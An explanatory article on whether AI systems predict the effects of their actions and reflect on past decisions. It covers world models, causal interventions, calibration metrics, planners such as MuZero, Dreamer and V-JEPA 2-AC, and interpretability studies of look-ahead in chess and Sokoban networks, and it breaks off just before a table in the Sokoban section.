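# Whether AI systems can simulate the effects of potential actions and reflect on past decisions

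## What it means to simulate an action and to reflect on one

Simulating an action means predicting its effects before taking it. Reflecting on an action means judging it afterwards and, if it went badly, working out why and choosing differently next time. AI researchers study both abilities in game-playing programs, in robots, and in language models (the text-predicting networks behind chatbots) that operate software for a user. The two abilities are easy to confuse with each other and with simply acting well.

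In this field, an *agent* is a system that chooses actions in an environment, observes what follows and chooses again. For example, a software agent might manage a company's server. The disk is nearly full, so an administrator tells the agent to free some space, and it finds a large old folder. Deleting the folder does no harm if no program needs it, but there is a 5% chance that one does, in which case a service breaks and the company loses 100 units. Archiving the folder, or moving it to slower storage where programs can still read it, leads to a certain loss of 2 units.

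### Predicting before acting

The *state* is everything about the server that affects what happens next, including whether a program uses the folder. The agent cannot see that fact. It gets an *observation*, which consists of file names, sizes, and dates. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps what it has observed so far to its next *action*, here deleting or archiving. The *transition function* gives the true probability of each next state, given the current state and an action. The agent isn't given this function, so it needs a *world model*, a learned predictor of how the environment will change if it takes a given action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers also use the term more loosely.

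To simulate an action, a system must predict what will happen if it takes that action. A forecast such as "the server will probably run normally tonight" averages over deleting and archiving, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that no amount of training removes the error this averaging causes as long as the options lead to different outcomes. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists the same dependence on actions among the features that distinguish a world model from other predictors. It adds that a world model can be run for many steps and that something downstream uses its predictions to make decisions.

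Running the model for many steps produces a *rollout*, a predicted sequence of states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how agents learn from reward, describes the procedure: a policy picks an action in the current state, the model generates the next state and reward, these are added to the record, and the process repeats from the new state. On the server, a rollout of deleting the folder might predict that the folder disappears and the disk has room, and that at midnight the billing program starts, looks for the folder, and stops. Predicting a single step would have shown only the free space. In practice, a planner often looks a fixed number of steps ahead, takes only the first action of its plan, observes what happens, and plans again.

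The agent can use its forecast to compare expected losses. Deletion has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 and archiving a loss of 2, so the agent archives. An agent with no forecast, only a preference for the quickest way to free space, would delete. The forecast does not have to be exact. The two options have equal expected losses when the chance of trouble is 2%, so the agent archives if its estimate is above 2% and deletes if it is below.

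### What the logs can and cannot tell the agent

An agent could estimate the risk of deleting a folder from the server's logs. Suppose they cover years of deletions by human administrators, and trouble followed 0.1% of them. An agent that uses this figure would calculate an expected loss of 0.1 for deletion, far below the 2 for archiving, so it would delete the folder. Its estimate would be too low by a factor of 50, because the administrators checked whether anything was using a folder before they deleted it, and the agent has not.

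Of 1,000 folders like this one, 50 are in use. The administrators find 49 of these through their checks and archive them. They delete the other 951 folders, and one of those deletions, or about 0.1%, causes trouble. An agent that deletes all 1,000 without checking causes trouble 50 times.

The usual notation distinguishes the two probabilities. $P(y \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $y$ among the cases in which someone happened to take action $a$. $P(y \mid do(a))$ is the probability of $y$ if the agent sets the action itself, regardless of what would have led others to take it. An action that sets something in the world this way is called an *intervention*. A third quantity concerns a case that is already over.

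| Question | Kind | Notation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What usually followed when someone deleted a folder? | Observation | $P(\text{trouble} \mid \text{delete})$ | 0.1% |
| What would deleting this folder do now? | Intervention | $P(\text{trouble} \mid do(\text{delete}))$ | 5% |
| The agent deleted it and a service went down. Would archiving have prevented that? | Counterfactual | $P(\text{no outage}_{\text{archive}} \mid \text{delete}, \text{outage})$ | Depends on what happened that night |

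The counterfactual question is about one server on one night, so even an exact 5% cannot answer it, because that figure describes many folders. To answer it, one infers from the outage the facts that nobody could see beforehand, holds those facts fixed, replaces deletion with archiving, and predicts again. If the billing program crashed because the folder was gone, archiving would have prevented the crash, but if a power supply happened to fail at midnight, the outage would have happened anyway.

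Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind the *do* notation, ranks the three kinds of question as levels. An answer at a higher level also settles the corresponding questions at lower levels, but a lower-level answer never settles a higher-level question. Pearl's short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the example of a drug trial, which measures what the drug does on average but can't be re-run on the same patients to see how they would have fared without the drug. A software agent, by contrast, may sometimes be able to restore a saved copy of the server and try the other option. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) matches the lower levels to familiar kinds of machine learning. Ordinary training on recorded data answers questions about observation, and multi-armed bandits, which are programs that try options and track the rewards, answer questions about intervention.

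According to Yu, recorded data can substitute for an intervention if they meet two conditions. They must include whatever influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and they must contain examples of every action under consideration in the situation at hand. The server's logs fail the first condition because they omit the administrators' checks. Even with the checks added, the logs would fail the second, because the administrators never deleted a folder that their check had flagged, so there is no record of what deleting one does.

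The agent could run the administrators' check itself, and then the 0.1% would apply to every folder that passes. Deleting the folders that pass and archiving the rest gives an average loss of about 0.2 per folder, plus the loss from running the check. This is better than both original options if the check adds little. The agent could also experiment, for instance by renaming the folder for a day and seeing whether anything breaks. Yu constructs a family of two-action problems in which any learner that can only observe falls short of the best policy in at least one problem, however much data it has, while a single informative intervention is enough to act perfectly.

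*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker version of the trap. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal odds. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time, and a model learns from recordings of the expert. In the recordings, a prize follows every opening, so $P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1$. The model then has to choose a box without the expert's knowledge, so its true chance of a prize is $P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = 1/2$. But if it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. An agent making the same mistake on the server would treat its own delete command as evidence that somebody had checked.

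Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the system's own actions as interventions and to learn only from the observations that follow. This requires knowing which variables influence which. The problem is smaller when the agent can observe what the expert knew. It is still a concern for language models, because much of their training text records people acting on knowledge they never wrote down.

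### The parts of reflection

Reflection usually starts when an outcome differs from what the agent predicted. *Reflection-Bench* (2024), a set of tests based on ideas from cognitive psychology, describes this prediction error as the trigger for the agent to recall what it did and simulate the choices it did not take. Reflection therefore depends on simulation both before the action, to predict its outcome, and afterward, to explore the alternatives. An agent that made no prediction needs an outside signal to prompt reflection.

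Suppose the agent sorted the folders by size, checked when the files last changed, concluded that the largest folder was abandoned, and deleted it. Billing stops at midnight. The agent first has to notice that something is wrong, then locate the error in its record. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the step where things went off course, which is the one to locate, from the step where the failure shows, which may come much later. In this example, the step to locate is the agent's conclusion that the folder was abandoned.

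Next it has to *assign* the error to a decision and identify what was wrong with the choice. The agent assumed the folder was unused because it was unchanged, but a program can read a file daily without changing it. Assignment also separates bad decisions from bad luck. If the agent had run the administrators' check and hit the one folder in 951 that the check misses, deletion would still have been the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.1 compared with 2, and the agent would have no reason to decide differently next time. It then has to *correct* the damage, say by restoring a backup, and finally *carry the lesson forward*. That lesson should be broader than "never delete the billing folder" but narrower than "never delete anything", which would leave the disk full.

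A system can do some parts of reflection and fail at others. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that the language models of that time struggled to find logical mistakes but could often fix one when told where it was. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,821 annotated records of agents doing tasks such as text adventures, household chores and web shopping. They asked two 2025 models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, whether each run had gone wrong, where, and why. Both models were right about whether a run had gone wrong about 94% of the time, but they answered all three questions correctly in sequence for fewer than 30% of the records.

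Huang and colleagues then tested whether good reflection on one failure was associated with avoiding a similar one later. For errors confined to a single step, agents avoided the repeat in 48.5% of cases when the model had got all three answers right, and in 37.3% of the rest. When the model had noticed and located the failure correctly, whatever its diagnosis, the rate was no higher, at 34.6% against 39.6% for the rest. These figures are observational. Failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid, so correct diagnosis may not explain all of the 11-point gap.

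### Acting well without doing either

An agent can archive the folder without predicting or reviewing anything. Suppose engineers train a network on a million simulated clean-ups, reinforcing choices that lead to low losses. The result is a *reactive* policy, which might map "large folder, recently read" directly to "archive". The trial and error took place in training, so the network need not represent an outage when it acts. According to *When to Plan* (2026), reactive agents decide quickly but may do poorly in situations unlike their training, while agents that always plan choose well but take longer.

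Good behaviour therefore does not show that an agent simulated anything. Yu proves this for one common design, in which a controller first predicts a future and then picks an action to match. For every such controller, there is a direct policy with no prediction step that behaves identically in every environment with the same inputs and outputs.

Changing the situation is more informative than watching a long run of successes. If the price of archiving rises from 2 to 10, an agent that computes expected losses switches to deletion at once, because deletion's expected loss of 5 is now lower. A policy that learned only under the old price keeps archiving. This test is not decisive, because the engineers might have varied the price in training, and the policy could then have learned to switch. Answering the question also requires evidence from inside networks and from mathematics. *General agents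 contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must encode a world model in its policy.

### Scoring an agent's probabilities

Planning and reflection both use probabilities, such as a 5% chance that a folder is in use or an 80% chance that a task will succeed. Suppose an agent gives each of ten tasks an 80% chance of success and succeeds at four. The agent is overconfident, because if 80% were right for each task and the tasks were independent, it would succeed at four or fewer less than 1% of the time.

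*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between mean confidence and success rate across groups of forecasts with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here there is only one group, so the error is |0.8 − 0.4| = 0.4.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give successes higher scores than failures. It is usually measured by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains AUROC as the share of all possible success-failure pairs in which the success got the higher score, with ties counting as half. For example, if four successes and six failures all get the same score, all 24 pairs are ties and the AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5, which is chance.

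The *Brier score*, which depends on both properties, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. For the ten tasks it is (4 × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.40. Other forecasts for the same tasks show that a forecast can do well on one measure and poorly on another (lower is better for the first two).

| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
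|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 40% for every task | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the four successes, 70% for the six failures | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1 |

Forecasting 40% for every task is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which tasks will fail. The 90/70 forecast sorts the tasks perfectly, though its numbers are further off than the original 80%. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor sorting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so they can be rescaled to match past results without losing any discrimination. Rescaling can't improve the constant 40% forecast in the same way, because all ten tasks would still have equal scores.

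Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They also warn that a model's internal probabilities, the confidence it states in words, and the hedging in its prose can differ, so a result about one does not carry over to the others.

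Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration. That seems right for the folder, where the decision depends on whether the chance of trouble is above or below 2%. An agent whose scores rank folders well but understate that chance will delete folders it should keep. But the claim seems wrong for an agent with ten tasks and a human colleague who has time to take over six of them. Only the order of the scores matters there, and the badly calibrated 90/70 forecast identifies exactly the right six.

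## Planning with a learned world model

A world model only makes predictions. A planner also needs a way to propose actions, a way to score the predicted results, and a rule for when to stop looking ahead and act.

### The planning loop

V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-arm controller that Meta researchers presented in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), runs a simple planning loop. It receives a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in a certain place, and tries to make the scene in front of its camera match the photograph.

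1. A network called an *encoder* converts the current camera image into *features*, a grid of numbers that summarise each patch of the image. It converts the goal photograph in the same way.
2. The planner draws 800 random action sequences. In the main experiments each sequence was a single action, a small change in the position, angle and grip of the robot's hand that moved it at most about 13 cm.
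3. The world model predicts the features of the camera image that would follow, or a rollout of them if the sequence has several actions.
4. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between the predicted features and the goal's features.
5. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones around them, and repeats this for ten rounds. Engineers call this search the *cross-entropy method*.
6. The arm carries out the first action of the winning sequence, the camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

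In general, a planner at time $t$ looks for the actions that maximise the expected sum of rewards over a rollout of $H$ steps:

$$J(a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{H} r(\hat{s}_{t+k},\, a_{t+k-1})\right]$$

Here $\hat{s}_{t+k}$ is the state that the world model predicts $k$ steps ahead, $r$ is the reward for reaching it, and $H$ is the *horizon*. For V-JEPA 2-AC, only the last predicted state counts, and its reward is minus the distance to the goal.

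The real objective has the same sum, but with states drawn from the true transition function. Zhu calls this substitution *certainty equivalence*, because the planner treats its model as if it were the world. This works as long as the model is accurate for the actions the planner considers, including those missing from the training data.

### Searching before each move or practising in advance

Learning from imagined experience goes back to Dyna, a design the computer scientist Richard Sutton published around 1990. A Dyna agent learns from each real step, fits a model to those steps, and practises on steps the model generates. Later systems differ in when they use the model.

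MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, uses a learned model to search ahead before every move. The current position is the root of a tree, and each branch is a possible action. The model predicts the reward for an action, which next actions look promising, and the *value* of the resulting position, which is the total reward expected from there on. The value estimate lets the search stop long before the end of the game. In board games, MuZero extended the tree 800 times per move, favouring branches that looked good or that it had rarely tried. It matched AlphaZero, its superhuman predecessor, at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero was given the rules for its search and MuZero had to learn a model from play. It also set a record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

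The Dreamer agents instead use the model during training. They train a policy on imagined rollouts, and the policy then picks real actions directly, without search. *World Models* describes this as moving the computation for planning into the training phase. The third version of Dreamer, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. It needed up to 100 million steps in the game.

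Its successor, Dreamer 4, was trained without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It learned a world model from the recordings, then learned to imitate the players, then improved on the imitation by practising inside the model. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed for diamonds, in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A policy that only imitated the players, built on Google's Gemma 3 model, made the pickaxe in 11%. A fixed series of prompts specified which item Dreamer 4 should get next, so it didn't have to work out the order of the steps.

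The result is more impressive as a test of the world model. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside the model and attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. The model also needed few examples of actions. When it was given the players' inputs for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it achieved 85% of the improvement from the full set of inputs on one measure of image accuracy, and all of the improvement on another. So a system can learn much of how a world looks and behaves from passive video, and then learn what its own actions do from a much smaller set of video with recorded actions.

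Searching at decision time is slow, but it can make it easy to switch to a new goal. V-JEPA 2-AC needs only a photograph of the new goal. A Dreamer policy acts quickly but needs more training to pursue a goal it wasn't trained on. MuZero falls between the two because it searches at each move but uses rewards and values it learned for one game.

### Predicting pixels or features

A world model can predict either the next camera image or only features of it. Video generators predict the image, usually by predicting a compressed code and decoding it into a picture. Dreamer's policy uses features, but its training also requires that those features be sufficient to reconstruct the image. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) drop that requirement and predict only features.

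Yann LeCun argued for this third approach in a 2022 position paper, while chief AI scientist at Meta. Much of an image is unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the exact movement of leaves behind a car. A model that predicts features can leave out these details, while one that reproduces the image has to model them. LeCun also wanted predictions at several levels, with coarse ones for the distant future and detailed ones for the next moment. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises the proposal as planning with such representations without reconstructing observations or modelling rewards explicitly.

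In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, the researchers tested the argument in practice. They ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, which they had adapted to the robot. They also tested Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations and does not plan. The rates below come from one laboratory, with about ten trials per task.

| System | Time per action | Reach a point | Grasp cup | Grasp box | Pick and place cup | Pick and place box |
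|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 16 seconds | 100% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Cosmos | 4 minutes | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Octo | No search | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC took 0.002 seconds per candidate and Cosmos took 0.3, a factor of 150. This gap is larger than the gap in total time because V-JEPA 2-AC also examined ten times as many candidates. The difference in success is harder to interpret because Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from, and the two models differ in size, design and training data as well as in what they predict. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a more systematic analysis of JEPA planners, which attributes their success to predicting features and conditioning the predictions on actions.

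If an encoder gives every image the same features, a world model can predict them perfectly, but they are useless for planning. Zhu's criterion for avoiding this collapse is *control sufficiency*, which means that an agent that sees only the features can do as well as one that sees the full history. V-JEPA 2-AC avoids the collapse by training its encoder first and then freezing it, but the features may still omit information a task needs.

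The evidence also does not show that reconstructing images is wasteful. In experiments that switched off DreamerV3's sources of learning in turn, its performance depended mostly on the world model's general objective, which includes reconstruction, and less on predicting rewards. LeCun's argument is strongest when the planner has to run the model thousands of times per decision. It matters less for Dreamer, which computes its predictions during training.

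### Robots that plan and models that only generate

Looking one action ahead is enough when every action that makes the scene look more like the goal also brings the robot closer to completing the task. It may not be enough for moving a cup across a table, because the hand may first have to move away from the destination to fetch the cup. The V-JEPA 2 researchers therefore did the long-range planning for such tasks themselves, supplying three photographs in turn that showed the object in the robot's grip, near its destination, and in place.

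The model in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026), Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2-AC, plans without this help. It receives one photograph of the final state and searches over sequences of several actions. The largest version has 8 billion parameters and learned from recordings of 12 kinds of robot. Zholus and colleagues also ran two *vision-language-action models*, policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements.

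| System | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The policies do best on the task that dominates their training data and badly on lifting, a word that rarely occurs there. RoboJEPA's results instead follow the difficulty of the task, as one would expect of a system that works out its actions from a goal, although the different kinds of instruction make the comparison rough. The 27% is also not a decline from V-JEPA 2-AC's 50% to 80%, because those results depended on the intermediate photographs.

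RoboJEPA improved steadily with scale. Zholus and colleagues measured prediction error over nine-step rollouts and fitted a curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, which closely predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. In simulated kitchens, the models gained abilities in a regular order as training compute grew. They could first move the hand to a position, then do so while holding an object, then get around an obstacle, and finally push an object towards a target.

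Better representations may help as much as scale. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around objects, reports 86.1% success on four families of robot-arm tasks, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its success rate to 58.3%, so a little under half of the gain came without changing the representation or the goal score.

The highest success rate of all provides the least evidence about planning. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's newest robot model as a vision-language-action model. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. One model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics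 2.5 moved the arms and hands. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts this covers or how long they took. Success at a familiar job doesn't show whether such a policy predicts the effects of its actions inside its network.

Google DeepMind's Genie models, by contrast, predict the effects of actions but do not choose them. Genie 3 (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) turns a text prompt into a video world that responds to a user's movements 24 times a second. The world stays largely consistent for a few minutes, and the model's visual memory goes back about one minute. When DeepMind placed an agent called SIMA in these worlds, SIMA chose actions to pursue its goals, while Genie 3 only generated what followed. An agent could plan with such a model or practise in it, but only using the actions the model accepts. For Genie 3 these are mainly movements through the scene, which is why Hafner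 and colleagues could not include it in their Minecraft comparison.

*Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced the opening of Genie 4 to subscribers on November 18, 2026, with real-time sound and editing. According to *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026), Gemini models run in the background to keep the generated world consistent, though long sessions still show visible flaws. Those models plan what the world should contain, but the user or agent still has to decide what to do in it.

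### Small errors add up

Suppose a world model has a 2% chance of error at each step, the errors are independent, and one error makes the rest of the rollout unusable. The chance that a 50-step rollout is error-free is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. For a 34-step rollout, it is about one half. To have a 90% chance of an error-free 50-step rollout, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.2% per step.

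Real errors can be milder or worse than this. If the model predicts the wrong shade for a wall, that doesn't affect where the robot should put its hand. But when a model predicts from its own slightly wrong output, its input is unlike its training data, so its next error may well be larger.

Systems usually limit prediction errors by replanning often. Each new observation replaces the predicted state with the real one, and all five steps of a five-step rollout from there are correct about 90% of the time. This takes more computation. A pick-and-place attempt with V-JEPA 2-AC took up to 18 actions, or nearly 5 minutes of planning, and the same attempt would take 72 minutes with Cosmos. RoboJEPA plans several steps ahead in a few seconds, but it uses multiple graphics processors.

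Replanning also can't undo a mistake that has broken something. And it doesn't make short rollouts sufficient, because some first moves only help much later. In RoboJEPA's obstacle task, a kitchen appliance stood between the hand and its target. With small models, the hand got stuck on the wrong side, where every direct move towards the goal ran into the appliance.

Another remedy is to train the model on its own rollouts so that it learns to handle its own errors. Zholus and colleagues first trained RoboJEPA to predict two steps in a row from its own output, but larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones at getting around the obstacle. When they extended the training rollouts to ten steps, success rose consistently with compute. Because longer rollouts require more computation per training step, they used them only in the last phase of training.

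### Search favours overestimated actions

Planning can go wrong even when the model's scores are right on average. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the model scores each with random noise that has a standard deviation of one unit. If the planner picks the action with the highest score, that score will be about 1.5 units too high on average. Searching more candidates increases the overestimate, to 2.5 units with 100 candidates and 3.2 with 1,000, but doesn't improve the chosen action.

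If the ten actions are equal, the chosen action turns out worse than predicted, but no other choice would have been better. The errors can lead to a worse choice when the model scores some actions more accurately than others. For example, an eleventh action might be one unit better than the rest and so familiar that the model scores it exactly. At least one of the ten noisy scores will still exceed its score 82% of the time, and the planner will then choose a worse action. In practice, the errors are also often systematic. If a model wrongly predicts that a hand can pass through a cup, the search can find that shortcut every time it runs.

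One remedy is an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained models whose scores the planner averages. Averaging four models with independent errors halves the noise, so the planner overrates the highest-scoring of ten actions by only about 0.8 units. This takes roughly four times the computation and does not reduce errors that the models share, for instance because they learned from the same recordings.

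The planner can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty, such as the amount by which the models disagree. If it subtracts one unit from each of the ten noisy scores in the example, the chance that any of them beats the familiar action falls from 82% to 21%. But the penalty also lowers the scores of good unfamiliar actions. A single uncertain action worth 1.5 units would beat the familiar one 69% of the time without the penalty and 31% of the time with it.

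To limit the problem, Hafner and colleagues train Dreamer 4 with a penalty when its policy strays far from its imitation of human players. This keeps the policy closer to situations the world model was trained on, but it may miss better strategies that no player used. They also don't give the world model the current task, so that only actions can directly influence its predictions. Otherwise the model could make the same error as in the example of the expert and the two boxes. Players who set out to find iron usually find it, so a model given that task might predict that the policy will find iron whatever it does.

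*Coarse Intent, Fine Physics* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model instead of an automatic search to read the forecasts. The task was to push a T-shaped block into a given position and angle. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed the pushes, and a separate world model predicted the next five steps, or 2.5 seconds of movement. (Some agents also use a language model for the prediction.) Astra saw the block's predicted path drawn over the camera image and could revise its plan before committing to it. Yin and colleagues ran 21 tasks in two separate deployments.

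| Who chooses the actions | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, without forecasts | 10 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Automatic search, starting from Astra's proposal | 3 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Astra, after seeing forecasts | 16 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

The worst and best results both came from runs with the same world model. In the first run, Astra completed nine tasks with the forecasts that it failed without them, but failed three that it completed without them. That net gain could be due to chance. In the second run, it gained nine tasks and lost none, which is unlikely to be chance.

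The way the search scored plans was probably a large part of the problem. It minimised the distance between image features, while Astra could see where the block would go. In separate trials without Astra and with a looser standard of success, a search that scored the block's predicted position succeeded in 24 of 63 attempts, while one that scored image features succeeded in 4. The search may also have exploited the model's errors, since it examined 9,000 candidates for each plan. In one task that Yin and colleagues traced in detail, Astra looked at only 21 previews over the whole attempt. They did not test a search that combined Astra's proposals with the better score, and they caution against generalising their result to all automatic search.

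They also tried penalizing uncertainty, but that search solved none of its 63 attempts. It estimated uncertainty by predicting the outcomes of four slightly altered versions of each plan, which left it with 75 candidates per round instead of 300. The estimate also measured how much the outcome changes when the push changes slightly, rather than how uncertain the model's prediction is. A model can have little uncertainty about a push even when a slight change to it would alter the outcome. A planner with this penalty may get its best score by hardly touching the block. The JEPA planners described above have a related problem, because they make a single prediction without estimating its uncertainty. *VJEPA* proposes predicting a range of possible futures instead, but *From Generation to Simulation* notes that the evidence for this approach is so far limited to theory and toy experiments.

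## Look-ahead inside networks that were given no world model

The planners in the last section combine a world model with a separate search procedure, but many capable networks are built without either. They take in a chess position or the start of a sentence and return a move or a word, with no visible steps in between. Training could still have taught such a network to look ahead internally, because looking ahead often leads to better choices. Strong play alone rarely shows whether a network looks ahead, since a reactive policy can also play well. A language model's account of how it chose a word is also unreliable, because it may not match the actual process. Researchers therefore examine the network's internal computation.

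### Reading a network and changing it

A network processes its input in layers, and the numbers each layer computes are its *activations*. *Probing* means training a much simpler program, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers. For example, researchers might record a chess network's activations in thousands of positions, along with the move the player should make two turns later. If the probe can predict that move in new positions, the activations contain information about it. The probe might also compute the answer itself, so researchers often run the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

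A probe can detect information that the network does not use. Suppose a server keeps a log of every folder that programs open. An engineer can learn from the log which folders are in use, but if no program reads the log, deleting it would not affect the programs. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. This is an intervention in the sense of the first section, applied to the inside of a network, whereas a probe only observes.

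The most common intervention is *activation patching*. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, copy some activations from one run into the other, and let the computation continue. If the output changes, the output depended on information at that location. Researchers can also set activations to zero (*ablation*) or add a chosen pattern to them (*steering*). All three methods need controls, because any large disturbance can disrupt a network. Even a well-controlled result shows only that the network uses information about the future, not how it computed that information.

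### A chess network that represents its next move but one

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, normally combines a network with a tree search similar to MuZero's. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the policy network, with the search switched off. This network processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move, and it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It was trained to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version, but it has no simulator to use when it chooses a move.

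Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so Leela makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. A network that finds the sacrifice has either learned to recognise this kind of position or taken the third move into account.

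To find positions where look-ahead was likely, the researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong, because a network that misses the best line of play may not represent it. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

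For each puzzle, they made an altered copy by changing a single piece or square, choosing changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could patch activations from the altered position into the original one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect of each patch as the fall in the *log odds* of the correct move, where a move with probability $p$ has log odds $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

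In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, which matter for obvious reasons. Patching that other square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

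Leela scores a move using only the squares where it starts and ends, so information about the third move must reach the first move's squares to influence the choice. Components called *attention heads* copy information between squares. When the researchers patched each head in turn, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. It often copied information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Cutting that one connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together.

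Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, so a "knight head" connects squares that are a knight's move apart. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers identified the piece that would make that move and blocked the matching heads from carrying information out of the square where it would land. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. These heads therefore seem to help work out what the piece could do from its future square.

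A probe given the first move's target identified the third move's target with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela. The probe shows that the network represents a specific future move, and the interventions show that its current choice depends on information stored at that move's square.

These results apply to difficult tactical puzzles that Leela solves, and the filtering made the puzzles more uniform. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the square Leela had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The figure for the original puzzles was 47%. The effects were weaker when the reply went elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether Leela compared several lines.

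*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles and alternative lines. Patching the fifth move's target square affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, though the effect's size varied greatly with the pattern of captures. Probes also detected the seventh move's target square, but with low accuracy. Cruz then selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as expected if its computation takes both lines into account.

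Cruz could not determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Because it depends on the type of puzzle, it seems more like a collection of tactical routines than a general search. But head 12 in layer 12 responds to similar patterns of moves whether they begin at the first move or the third, so the network seems to reuse a routine at different distances ahead.

### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

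In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network on the game using only rewards, with no world model or built-in search. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it carries activations over from one step to the next, so it can build a plan gradually.

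The researchers trained probes to predict several features of the network's future play. They then altered the activations so that a probe's prediction changed, and checked whether the network's play changed to match. The F1 score in the table accounts for both missed and false predictions, and 100% is perfect.

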